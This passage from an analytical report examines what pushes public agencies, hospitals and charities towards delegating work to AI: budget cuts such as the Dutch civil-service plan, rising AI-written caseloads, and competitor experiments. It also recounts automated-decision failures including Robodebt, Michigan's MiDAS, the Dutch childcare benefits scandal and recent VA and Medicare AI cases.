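Some of the apparent lag in government hospitals also has little to do with public ownership. In the 2024 survey, 64 percent of government hospitals were neither using generative AI nor planning to within a year, compared with 38 percent of nonprofit hospitals. The difference disappeared when Everson and colleagues adjusted for size, location, record software and earlier experience with AI. However, adjusting for earlier experience may hide part of the effect of public ownership, which could be one reason a hospital lacked that experience.

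### What firms do when they learn about rivals

Surveys that compare different owners can't separate the effect of competition from the effects of other differences between them. Three experiments with firms partly address this by changing what managers believe about their competitors.

*Innovation without borders*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, reports an experiment they added to a European Central Bank survey in late 2025. They asked 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries to guess what share of similar firms had invested in AI in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. On average, firms guessed 14 percentage points too low for their own country. A random half of the firms then received the true figures. All the firms were then asked what they expected competitors to do and how much of their own investment over the next year would go to AI. Firms that had received the figures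 planned to put 10.1 percent of their investment into AI, compared with 8.3 percent for the others.

Baumann and colleagues then worked out how much of this change came from the change in beliefs. Suppose two firms both underestimate the share of their competitors investing in AI by 10 points. One sees the true figure and closes 8 points of the gap, while the other learns nothing. If the first then plans to put 6 points more of its investment into AI than the second, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75 points for each point its belief changed. Across the whole sample, the effect was 0.57. A firm that expects another 10 percent of its domestic competitors to invest in AI therefore raises AI's share of its own investment by 5.7 points. News about foreign firms had no measurable effect.

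This could reflect competition, as firms try not to fall behind, or learning, because a technology that similar firms are buying is probably worth a look. Even a monopolist could learn this way. To help separate the two explanations, Baumann and colleagues split the sample by how far a few large firms dominated each market. They found an effect of 0.80 in the less concentrated half and 0.42 in the more concentrated half. If learning is equally strong in both, it explains at most about half of the effect in the less concentrated markets. A tax office could also learn by watching other tax offices, so this part of the effect could occur there too. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the information shifted beliefs too weakly in the less concentrated half to give a reliable estimate.

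An earlier experiment doesn't support it. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test that asked roughly 3,000 Italian firms whether they planned to adopt robots or AI. Information about competitors raised plans to use robots by 6.7 points but had no detectable effect on plans to use AI, although the study could have missed a modest one. The effects were somewhat larger in more concentrated markets, the opposite of the later result, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

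The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The Italian one measured whether a firm would use AI at all, and the European one found no clear effect on that outcome either. The European experiment did find a change in how much firms planned to spend. Nearly four in five firms in its uninformed group already planned to spend something on AI, so few were left to persuade.

Both experiments measured plans, whereas Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* measured whether German firms had adopted AI a year after some of them were told about its documented productivity gains or about adoption rates in their industry. Firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who read the information had real authority to decide. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned about competitors' adoption. A tax office does not face this part of the pressure because it has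 no prices to cut. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their business, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of being driven out of the market.

The three experiments make it plausible that firms respond to each other's use of AI, partly for reasons that would also apply to a school or a council. None of them changed the number of competitors a firm had, so they don't show that stronger competition raises adoption.

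### From use to delegation

Hospitals mostly use AI for drafting and recommending. Richwine and colleagues found that 73 percent of hospitals used AI to write clinical notes, 70 percent to predict inpatient outcomes, 54 percent to support clinical decisions and 41 percent to recommend treatments. Just over half used it in scheduling and billing, where software can more easily act without a person checking each case. The questionnaire did not cover who made the final decision in any of these uses.

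Checks on the AI were patchy even when people made the final decision. In the 2024 survey, about two thirds of the hospitals using predictive AI had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own patients, and 53 percent monitored most or all of them once they were in use. A nurse can ignore a sepsis warning, but she can't judge how much to trust it if nobody has compared past warnings with patients' outcomes.

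Counting users can rank organisations in the wrong order by how much work they delegate to AI. An insurer might have five engineers supervise an AI system that settles all its small claims, while its other 1,000 employees never use AI. Its adoption rate would be 0.5 percent, far below that of an agency where half the staff use a chatbot only to polish their letters. Self-reports add other errors. People may not know that their software contains AI, or may not admit to using a chatbot if they are unsure whether their employer allows it.

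Firms have so far made limited use of AI. Foster and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, and that workers used it mainly for tasks such as writing and analysing documents. More than 80 percent of the firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. In Gallup's latest survey, frequent users said they spent less time writing and searching for information, but most noticed no change in the mental effort their work took. The near-equal rates in government and business therefore come from a period when few firms had gained much of an advantage over their rivals from AI, so firms that used it less were at little competitive disadvantage.

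## Budgets, staff cuts and rising caseloads

A funder can push a sheltered organisation towards AI by cutting its budget and leaving managers to work out which tasks software can take over. The Dutch government has announced something close to this for much of its central civil service. The public can also create pressure by filing more claims, complaints and lawsuits, which leaves an office with the same budget less time for each one. AI has made these documents very easy to write, so it may be adding to the work that governments hope it will do.

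### The Dutch plan

On 26 October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it would cut about 25,000 full-time posts from central government. The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026) gives the savings targets as €900 million a year by 2027 and €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Police and defence are exempt, and so are the courts, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026). Most of the cuts will fall on ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy, such as those that collect taxes and pay benefits. Eric van der Burg, the junior minister in charge, wrote to parliament that departments in these organisations could be cut by 45 or even 60 percent.

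The plan would remove 15 to 16 percent of central government's roughly 160,000 full-time posts. The remaining 135,000 would still be more than at any time between 2000 and 2018, when the number stayed between 115,000 and 125,000. Joop's *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid* instead puts the cut at one job in five, which would be right if the exempt services held about 35,000 of the posts. Kram and Box (2026), in *Waarom bezuinigingen op ambtenaren veel geld kosten*, put it at 11 percent of the officials covered by the cuts. That would require about 227,000 such officials, more than the whole civil service employs, so Kram and Box may be counting other public bodies too.

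AI's role in the plan is less definite than the headlines suggest. The cabinet will present its plans for AI early in 2027, the year by which it wants to save €900 million, so the first savings will have to come mostly from elsewhere. Van der Burg expects the main gain from simpler policy with fewer exceptions, according to Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026). He also wants fewer evaluations of laws and fewer advisory bodies, which he says number 176. *Van der Burg plans to use more AI* (Darroch, 2026) adds standard IT systems to the list. As an example of AI's use, Van der Burg told reporters that digital systems could check many tax returns with fewer staff. This would go beyond drafting, because the software would determine which returns officials never check.

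Much of the €3.5 billion also predates the announcement, since Kram and Box note that it includes cuts by the previous cabinet. That cabinet's target rose to €1 billion a year in 2029, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Vernieuwing van de rijksdienst* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The present coalition added two more targets, which reach €0.4 billion and €1 billion a year in 2030. If the three do not overlap, they total €2.4 billion. Successive cabinets therefore chose most of the savings before anyone had planned how AI would deliver them.

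Van der Burg was more specific about AI in June 2026, in *Modernisering van de overheid* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026). In 2023, half of the posts in the core ministries were overhead, meaning line management and internal services. He wanted to reduce this share towards 35 percent, using AI where possible. To reach 35 percent, a ministry of 1,000 people that kept all 500 of its other staff would have to cut its overhead from 500 posts to about 270, losing nearly half of its managers and support staff and 23 percent of its workforce.

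In the same letter, Van der Burg wrote that shrinking the government's system of internal checks would mean accepting more risk, including the risk that some spending breaks the rules. The review of these checks also covers the role of the data protection authority and the national audit office, and the rules for regulators. A government that uses more AI would normally need such bodies more, because few others have the power to inspect a system that treats people wrongly.

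The Dutch deficit is already one of the smallest in the European Union, so a fiscal emergency does not explain the plan, although the long-term outlook causes concern. Van der Burg cited motions in parliament that called for a 20 percent rise in government productivity through AI. His other two reasons, given in an interview with Van Trigt (2026), in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, were that the state is the biggest competitor of other employers looking for staff and that public support for government is falling. His point about staff reverses Baumol's cost disease, in which rising pay in firms makes public services more expensive. Van der Burg worries instead that public services take workers whom firms need.

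### Doubts about the savings

Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public service, told EenVandaag that the government should first have asked which people each department had hired in the past six years, why, and what they had achieved. Tom Lash, a journalist who covers government, makes a similar objection in NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen*. Van der Burg declined to say which departments he had in mind. Dagblad010's *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026) reports that a member of parliament compared his letter to an empty shell in a debate on 3 November.

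Dividing €3.5 billion by 25,000 gives €140,000 per post, probably more than an average official costs. If so, some of the €3.5 billion would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from outside contractors, whose share of staff spending would be limited to 10 percent under the June letter.

Earlier cabinets also promised a smaller civil service, but it grew from 139,000 people in 2021 to 168,000 in 2025. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, noted that it gained 3,934 full-time posts in the first half of 2025. In May 2026 Van der Burg (2026) himself attributed growth in government jobs partly to extra tasks, such as the energy transition and schemes to repair past wrongs. Parliament can keep adding such tasks whatever the staffing target is. An agency that has seen several targets missed may also reasonably expect this one to be missed, and so see little reason to start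 a painful reorganisation around AI.

Some agencies that face cuts already have too few people. Van der Meer mentioned the prison service and the agency that maintains roads and waterways. According to Joop, the tax office often fails to collect what it is owed, and the benefits agency UWV has long waiting times for reassessing disability claims. The Netherlands has 70.9 public employees per thousand inhabitants, against a European Union average of 94, so it is hard to argue that the state is unusually large. Van der Meer also thought the minister overrated AI, because much of the work involves direct contact with citizens and businesses.

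These doubts make it less likely that the Netherlands will lose 25,000 posts, but the agencies that do lose staff are no less likely to delegate to AI. If parliament keeps the rules and exceptions that Van der Burg wants to scrap, those agencies will have fewer people to decide the same cases. Their managers might then adopt AI systems in a hurry, with less testing than a planned programme would allow.

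### Cuts at the US Agriculture Department

Many federal employees in the United States left their jobs in 2025 before anyone had shown that AI could do their work. Roughly 300,000 left, judging by a comparison in The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026), after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency set out to reshape the workforce. Kram and Box put the reduction at 11 percent. The 300,000 presumably includes people who would have retired or resigned anyway, some of whom agencies replaced, so it overstates the number of posts that disappeared.

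Cutbacks have left the US Department of Agriculture without the staff and contract support to have people check or approve what AI systems do, according to Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and leads on security there. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that, at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rojas called the common advice to keep a human in the loop in this way "untenable". He said AI tools would have to do the work and then report back.

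Human checks are vulnerable to cuts because of their cost. If an AI system takes 10,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes checking each, the agency needs about 42 full-time checkers. If it loses ten of them, the other 32 have about 92 seconds per action, or 46 seconds if the system's workload then doubles. Checking only a sample costs less and may catch patterns of error, but most actions then take effect before anyone sees them.

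Rojas would give AI agents minimal privileges and a minimal role, and would let them work without a person only in an agency that had a good framework for managing risk and had analysed its networks. He also wanted a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network that separates internal systems from the outside. Under a "zero trust" approach, the agency would continuously verify and monitor every user and tool, even inside its own network. He thought suppliers would have to get much better at putting AI into the tools the agency buys, and he wanted national regulation of AI, citing railways and nuclear energy as precedents.

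These safeguards mainly limit what a system can reach and how much damage it can do there, which suits network security, Rojas's field. They would do much less for a farmer whose loan application an AI system refused for a bad reason, because the system could misread the file without exceeding its permissions. An agency that dropped human review of such decisions would need other protections that also take staff, such as an appeal to an official with time to read the case.

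Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser on technology at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. He favoured keeping humans in the loop and thought AI posed a real threat to security. He said that someone who gives a gun to a child remains responsible for the consequences. The two officials were partly talking about different things. Rojas was describing what his agency could afford, while Phogat was talking about who is responsible for the result, which doesn't change when the budget shrinks.

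Will gives no figures for the department's losses, and Rojas was giving an opinion at a conference, not announcing a policy. Still, Rojas links a budget cut to the end of human checking more directly than any survey of AI use does. He gave lack of resources as the reason, not that the tools had become so reliable that checking was a waste of time. His agency also has no competitor that could have forced the decision on it.

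### Britain and France

In October 2026 the British Treasury set out £16 billion of efficiencies and savings. It mentioned AI in places but did not say how much of the total would come from it, according to The Straits Times. Auditors who later examine the savings will have no AI target to compare them with. If a department closes an office and installs an AI system in the same year, it can credit the saving to either.

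Bolton and Ainsley (2026), in *Government may need to rethink its search area*, argue that automating contact with citizens brings fewer improvements than departments expect. They think the savings behind the 2025 spending review will more likely come from AI in back-office work. Both work for the consultancy Baringa, which gives them an interest in where departments look for savings, but the claim is plausible. A chatbot may answer simple questions and still leave the difficult calls to a person, and the slow part of a case is often the paperwork. If they are right, citizens could keep talking to a human official while AI did more and more of the work of preparing their cases.

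Parts of the British state are not ready for much AI, and a savings target can be set years before the records and systems it depends on are in place. Almost 10 percent of English health trusts still had no electronic patient records in February 2025. Until the AI minister intervened in October 2026, civil servants were under official guidance to use AI only when needed, partly to limit its environmental impact.

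The French government, by contrast, has said that it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants or dehumanises relations between citizens and the administration. But it also said in June 2026 that it was giving an AI assistant to all public-sector workers, after a ten-month trial in which the assistant reduced the time spent on writing by about 12 percent and on summarising documents by 16 percent.

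Governments evidently have some choice about how they respond to tight budgets. France has run much larger deficits than the Netherlands in recent years, yet France is the one that has refused to replace officials with AI. That refusal is a statement of policy, however, and a later government could drop it. It also doesn't rule out leaving posts empty when people retire and expecting the remaining staff to manage with the AI assistant.

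At the French rates, an official who spends half her time writing and a quarter summarising documents would save 12 percent of her writing time and 16 percent of her summarising time, or about 10 percent of her week. Few officials do that much of either. A manager at the US State Department estimated that its chatbot saves people about two hours a week, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week. To remove 15 percent of posts through AI alone, and far more in some departments, the Dutch government would need better tools than these or would have to let AI complete whole tasks. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, estimated in 2024 that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time, but critics objected that it had used AI to produce the estimate.

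### Charities and their funders

In their budget, the Dutch coalition parties D66, VVD and CDA also agreed to cut subsidies by €189 million a year. At least some of this money presumably supports nonprofits. A charity that loses a grant may want AI to do the work of staff it can no longer pay, but it also has less money to buy and install a system. American hospitals with the weakest finances adopted AI least. A small charity short of money would more likely start with a cheap chatbot for letters and grant applications than with a system that handles its clients' cases.

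Funders can also press for AI directly. An essay in Nonprofit Quarterly warns that AI could reach charities as another unfunded mandate from outside. It describes large philanthropic programmes that pay for AI tools to help frontline workers with heavy caseloads. Some of these programmes combine grants with investments that earn a return, so commercial motives may influence which tools the workers get. Charities with government contracts also have to deal with the AI systems those agencies choose.

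The pressure to delegate to AI then reaches a charity through the protected income that shelters it from the market. Suppose a foundation that pays for 70 percent of a hostel's costs asks all its grantees to assess residents with the same AI tool. The hostel could refuse without losing residents to a rival, but it might not survive losing the grant. A charity with an endowment, or with twenty small funders, has much more freedom to refuse.

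The essay recommends that charities refuse tools that damage their mission or their clients' trust, and tell other charities why. It also suggests that they write human review and a right of appeal into their agreements with funders and agencies. The essay argues from experience and doesn't count the funders who require AI or the charities that have adopted it under pressure. The evidence for this pressure on charities is therefore much thinner than the evidence for pressure from government budgets.

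### Agentic flooding

Rising demand can strain an agency as much as a budget cut. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) studied surges that come from people using AI to deal with government. They call a surge agentic flooding if AI use increases the number or complexity of requests and this substantially strains the service. Their definition of AI agents includes ordinary chatbots. There are precedents from before AI, such as Boston's app for requesting city services, which increased reports by 33 percent when it was introduced.

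Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including courts, taxes and immigration. An AI model with web access proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. After a first human check, AI models gathered and reviewed evidence on the remaining 2,210, and a person then decided which to accept. Each case had to pass three tests:

- AI could plausibly make this type of request easier, for instance by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
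- An official statement or other good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fits this explanation. A rising line in the statistics was not enough.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, had attributed the change to the public's use of AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed, fewer than 4 percent of the candidates. The largest group, 19 cases, concerned courts and legal services. In 87 percent of cases, people used AI to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply and generally handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became more complex in 90 percent of cases, more numerous in 60 percent, and both in half. Most people acted in good faith, but the cases also include fake medical certificates in Brazil and organised campaigns to challenge American voter rolls.

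Some social courts in Germany, which hear disputes over benefits and social insurance, reported a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 and attributed it largely to AI-written claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. People who lose a benefit now challenge the decision more often because it has become easy, though there is no evidence that they win more often. A court that took on 55 percent more cases with the same judges would have about 35 percent less time for each. If it spent as long on each case as before, its backlog would grow by more than half a year's work every year.

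Government officials themselves attributed the surge to AI in 58 of the 84 cases, or 69 percent. The selection rules excluded every surge that nobody had attributed to AI, so this figure does not measure how often officials blame AI for surges in general.

Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't establish cause. They have figures over time for only 25 cases, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A change in benefit rules or a weak economy can also increase a court's caseload. A judge may recognise AI-written text but cannot know whether the claimant would have sued without AI. Officials who want a larger budget also have a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't reflect badly on their own management.

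In reply, Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would have to account for the same mistake in many countries, services and publications. This is somewhat persuasive, but officials read the same news about AI, which may have led them to the same mistake. The study could equally have missed many cases, because staff can spot AI in a long letter but not in a standard form that AI has filled in. Comparing services that accept free text with similar ones that use fixed forms, before and after 2022, would provide better evidence than officials' impressions.

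### Fees, staff or AI

An agency with more requests than it can handle can deter some of them or increase its capacity. Deterring requests means fewer people get a decision, while increasing capacity can change who makes the decisions.

| Response | How soon it can help | Who decides the cases | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, caps or compulsory appointments | Quickly | Officials | People with good claims may give up |
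| More staff | After recruitment and training | Officials | Higher pay bill |
| Fixed forms and digital identity checks | Often after years | Officials, or fixed rules in simple cases | Investment and often new laws |
| AI in processing | Fairly soon for single steps | Officials or AI, depending on the system | Legal limits, errors and reliance on suppliers |

Governments had responded explicitly to flooding in 56 percent of the cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added obstacles such as fees or access limits in 14, and made small changes to the service in 13. The AI tools mostly handled one step, such as sorting public comments or detecting forged certificates, and few of these agencies had let AI decide anything.

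Fees and similar obstacles are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation. But these measures deter poorer and less confident people most, and many places forbid fees for welfare applications. A fee also doesn't limit the length of a submission, so a claimant who has paid it can still send 4,000 pages.

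Hiring is the obvious way to keep people in charge, but it conflicts with plans to cut staff. An agency that lost 15 percent of its staff while requests rose by 20 percent would have 41 percent more requests per employee. AI can then look like the only way to avoid both a larger pay bill and turning people away. Refusing AI also becomes more expensive when applicants use it, because a claimant can add fifty pages to a letter at almost no cost and the office must pay staff to read them.

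Using AI to process claims would not solve the whole problem either. Many governments budget for benefits assuming that some eligible people will never apply. If 70 percent of eligible people claim a benefit and AI helps raise the share to 85 percent, payments rise by 21 percent, even if processing costs nothing. The government must then find the money or make the benefit less generous.

Schmitz and colleagues do not expect services to collapse, because governments can add obstacles quickly. But they think governments may use obstacles by default, because a redesign takes too long if it starts after a surge has begun. Benefits officials and judges could then still decide every case that reaches them, while fewer of the people entitled to a decision get one.

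## Case reports of automated decisions in public agencies

Public agencies let software decide cases long before today's AI. In the 2010s, benefit agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used it to look for people they had overpaid, and each wrongly pursued tens of thousands. None of these agencies had a competitor. The Australian and Michigan systems followed fixed rules, and the Dutch one was a statistical model that scored applications. All three were much simpler than a modern language model, so they provide little evidence of how accurate AI would be in the same job now. But the reasons for delegating are unusually well documented, especially in Australia, because courts and inquiries have published much of what officials wrote to each other at the time.

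### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits based on people's income each fortnight. It compared the income people reported with what their employers had told the tax office. A difference could mean an overpayment, but an official had to get pay records from the person or the employer to find out. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official wrote in November 2014 that the comparison had flagged 260,000 people for one year and that the department could review about 30,000. Her colleagues proposed to calculate the remaining debts automatically from the tax data.

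A January 2015 brief on the Australian scheme later known as Robodebt estimated gross savings of A$1.2 billion from 866,857 reviews, more than enough to pay for every other proposal in the package. Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, had just asked for ways to protect welfare spending, particularly against fraud. The Cabinet committee that controls spending approved the scheme in March 2015.

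*Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the department stopped using its legal power to get pay records from employers. Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The new system sent letters automatically, and people had to enter their past pay online, sometimes from several years earlier. If they did not reply or left gaps, the system filled in an average from the tax data. The department had been investigating about 20,000 cases a year, and planned 783,000 for 2016–17.

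An example with simplified benefit rules shows the problem with the average. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on a benefit, correctly reporting no income. The benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. Her tax record shows only that she earned A$26,000 that year.

average income: 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight  
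benefit due at that income: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50  
apparent overpayment: (500 − 50) × 13 = A$5,850

She owes nothing, but the department would bill her for A$5,850. In the early months it would probably have added a 10 percent recovery fee, for a total of A$6,435.

If the tax record had given the right dates for her job, the average would have been correct, because her pay was steady. For people with irregular hours, the average would have been wrong even with the right dates. Averaging could also help someone. A man on the benefit all year who earned A$2,600 in a single fortnight and hid it would have an average of A$100 a fortnight and no debt. But the department's early analysis found that averaging raised debts by 13 percent overall.

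The error did not depend on a computer, since staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 cases while the online system was being built. But checking with employers had limited how many people the department could pursue. Once the department dropped that step, software let it raise each extra debt at almost no cost.

In November 2014, officials in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, warned that averaging was inconsistent with it and that nobody could defend such debts in a tribunal. The department's lawyers gave similar but more cautious advice in December. The proposal that reached Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while the proposal was being prepared. The commission cleared Morrison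 and three others of corrupt conduct.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced widespread criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017. In April Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had, and focused on unclear letters and poor service. The department then resumed the scheme, which a warning from the Ombudsman could have ended. The commission's other finding of corruption was that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

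Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom paid a total of A$751 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts.

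Robodebt also lost money. In July 2023, the prime minister read out the royal commission's estimates that the scheme had cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million (Australian Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The A$475 million in compensation that the court approved in 2026 raises the loss above A$1 billion, nearly as much as the savings promised in the brief.

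### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to replace an ageing computer system. Press reports say that the agency shed about a third of its staff around the same time. MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Deciding fraud is much harder to automate because fraud requires intent, and a discrepancy between two records can't show whether someone lied, misread a form or worked for an employer who made a mistake.

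Claimants in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, alleged that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt spread earnings over fortnights. It then sent an online questionnaire and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Many people had stopped claiming benefits by then and no longer checked their accounts. The penalty could be four times the benefit, so a person accused of wrongly collecting $3,000 could owe $15,000, including repayment.

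A state review made public in December 2016 found that 93 percent of the fraud findings made by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's computer system were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) later gave a lower figure, reporting that the agency had reversed 47.5 percent of the cases reviewed so far that year, out of about 28,000 from 2013 to 2015.

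Robert Charette's 2018 account in *IEEE Spectrum* helps to explain the difference. Of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone, 85 percent were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. Staff may have received easier cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much their involvement helped. It probably helped somewhat, but they were still wrong nearly half the time, perhaps because they started from a file that already suggested fraud.

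The agency said that from autumn 2015 employees would double-check fraud findings, so fully automated findings lasted about two years. It kept the software much longer. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was still waiting to replace technology it called antiquated.

### Dutch childcare benefits

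The Dutch tax authority's motive was more political. In 2013 news broke that organised groups had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, and politicians demanded a crackdown. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, examined how this crackdown ended in injustice. Members of parliament and the press had created hype about fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Budget cuts and digitisation also left people with less help to fill in forms, while stricter laws led agencies to punish people for innocent mistakes.

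Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The model took over choosing whom to investigate. Officials still examined the high-scoring applications and made the decisions, but they were not told why a score was high. The authority also treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

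Most of the financial ruin came next, when the authority often reclaimed the entire benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid their own full share of the childcare costs. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all €10,000. This practice came from the authority's reading of the law, not from a software requirement, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019.

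Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021) describes a decade of mismanagement in which about 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros after false accusations of fraud. Later accounts put the number of parents in the tens of thousands. Authorities took hundreds of children from their homes. Robodebt and MiDAS decided cases without review, while the Dutch model only made recommendations to an official, but this hardly helped the Dutch families.

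### How the errors came to an end

| Case | Warning | End of the practice | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Internal legal advice, 2014 | November 2019 | Settlements in 2021 and 2026 |
| MiDAS | Press reports and a lawsuit, 2015 | Autumn 2015 | Refunds in 2017, a settlement in 2022 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | National Ombudsman's report, 2017 | Court ruling in 2019, model dropped in 2020 | €30,000 a family, pledged in 2020 |

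Loss of customers played no part in any of these cases. Much of the correction came through the courts, but slowly. The Australian government ignored numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, which left the judge little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, which led the government to concede in November that her debt was unlawful. An agency can keep collecting unlawful debts for years if it gives way only to the few people who sue.

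In Michigan, local television reporters spent a year reporting on the flaws in MiDAS, and a congressman, Sander Levin, called for a review of every automated fraud case (Michigan Public, 2016). The state's supreme court did not confirm until 2022 that claimants could sue for damages. In the Netherlands, journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking about the benefits cases until parliament held its first inquiry into them, which published *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020).

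Elections were a weak remedy. Australia's governing coalition won in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. Elections did more to bring out the facts. The Australian opposition promised a royal commission and set one up after winning in 2022. The commission's evidence led to the reopening of a settlement of about A$112 million that had seemed final, and then to the much larger payment in 2026.

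Shelter from competition probably made the errors last longer. Robodebt continued for almost three years after its flaws became public, and a bank that invented debts for its own customers could not have kept those customers for that long. But competition protects people who pay for a service and can leave. A private debt collector works for creditors, and may keep their business while treating debtors badly. The government was in effect Robodebt's paying customer, and putting the work out to tender would not have changed its belief that it was getting a good deal.

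Shelter from competition also made the harm easier to remedy. The Australian government could cancel all the debts, refund hundreds of millions of dollars and pay compensation years later because it had tax revenue and still existed. A firm with liabilities that large might have gone bankrupt and paid its victims only a fraction of what it owed them. Public agencies also need a legal basis for what they do, which gave Robodebt's victims an argument that a firm's dissatisfied customers often lack.

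It was easier to repay parents than to return their children. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that two parents who had testified to the second inquiry were still fighting to get their children back from foster care.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and published rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit them. It did not recommend a ban. With such safeguards, outside experts might have caught the problem with averaging early, since any of them who saw the formula could have worked through an example like the one above.

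### Recent cases with AI

In 2025 an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency used a language model to identify contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code and found that it gave the model only the beginning of each contract. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged over 2,000 contracts, and by June 2025 the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of those. People made the final decisions, so the model's errors do not show how many cancellations were mistaken.

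The other case concerns disability and similar claims at the VA. In July 2026, VA officials said that AI would not replace human claims processors, according to Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said that some employees were reporting that the tools gave incorrect information. By November, employees were making more serious complaints. They told Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that an automated tool meant to speed up claims review made mistakes that could delay benefits or lead to their denial.

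Both accounts may be true, since a processor who still formally makes the decision may have no time to check what the software extracted from a medical record. The reports come from employees, who may also fear for their jobs, and errors can increase for other reasons, such as staff shortages. The VA had not withdrawn the tool when Hogan's article appeared.

Medicare began a trial in six states in January 2026 in which contractors use AI to help decide whether it should pay for certain treatments. Only a clinician may decide to refuse coverage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, sued for the programme's records in March. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) argues that the documents show the need for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions. EFF already favoured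 such limits, but it had to sue to get the records, which suggests that patients would have had little chance of finding out how the system worked.

Some agencies have withdrawn AI before it did much harm. In January 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Britain's welfare department had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, partly because officials could not make them reliable enough.

### Cases that nobody reports

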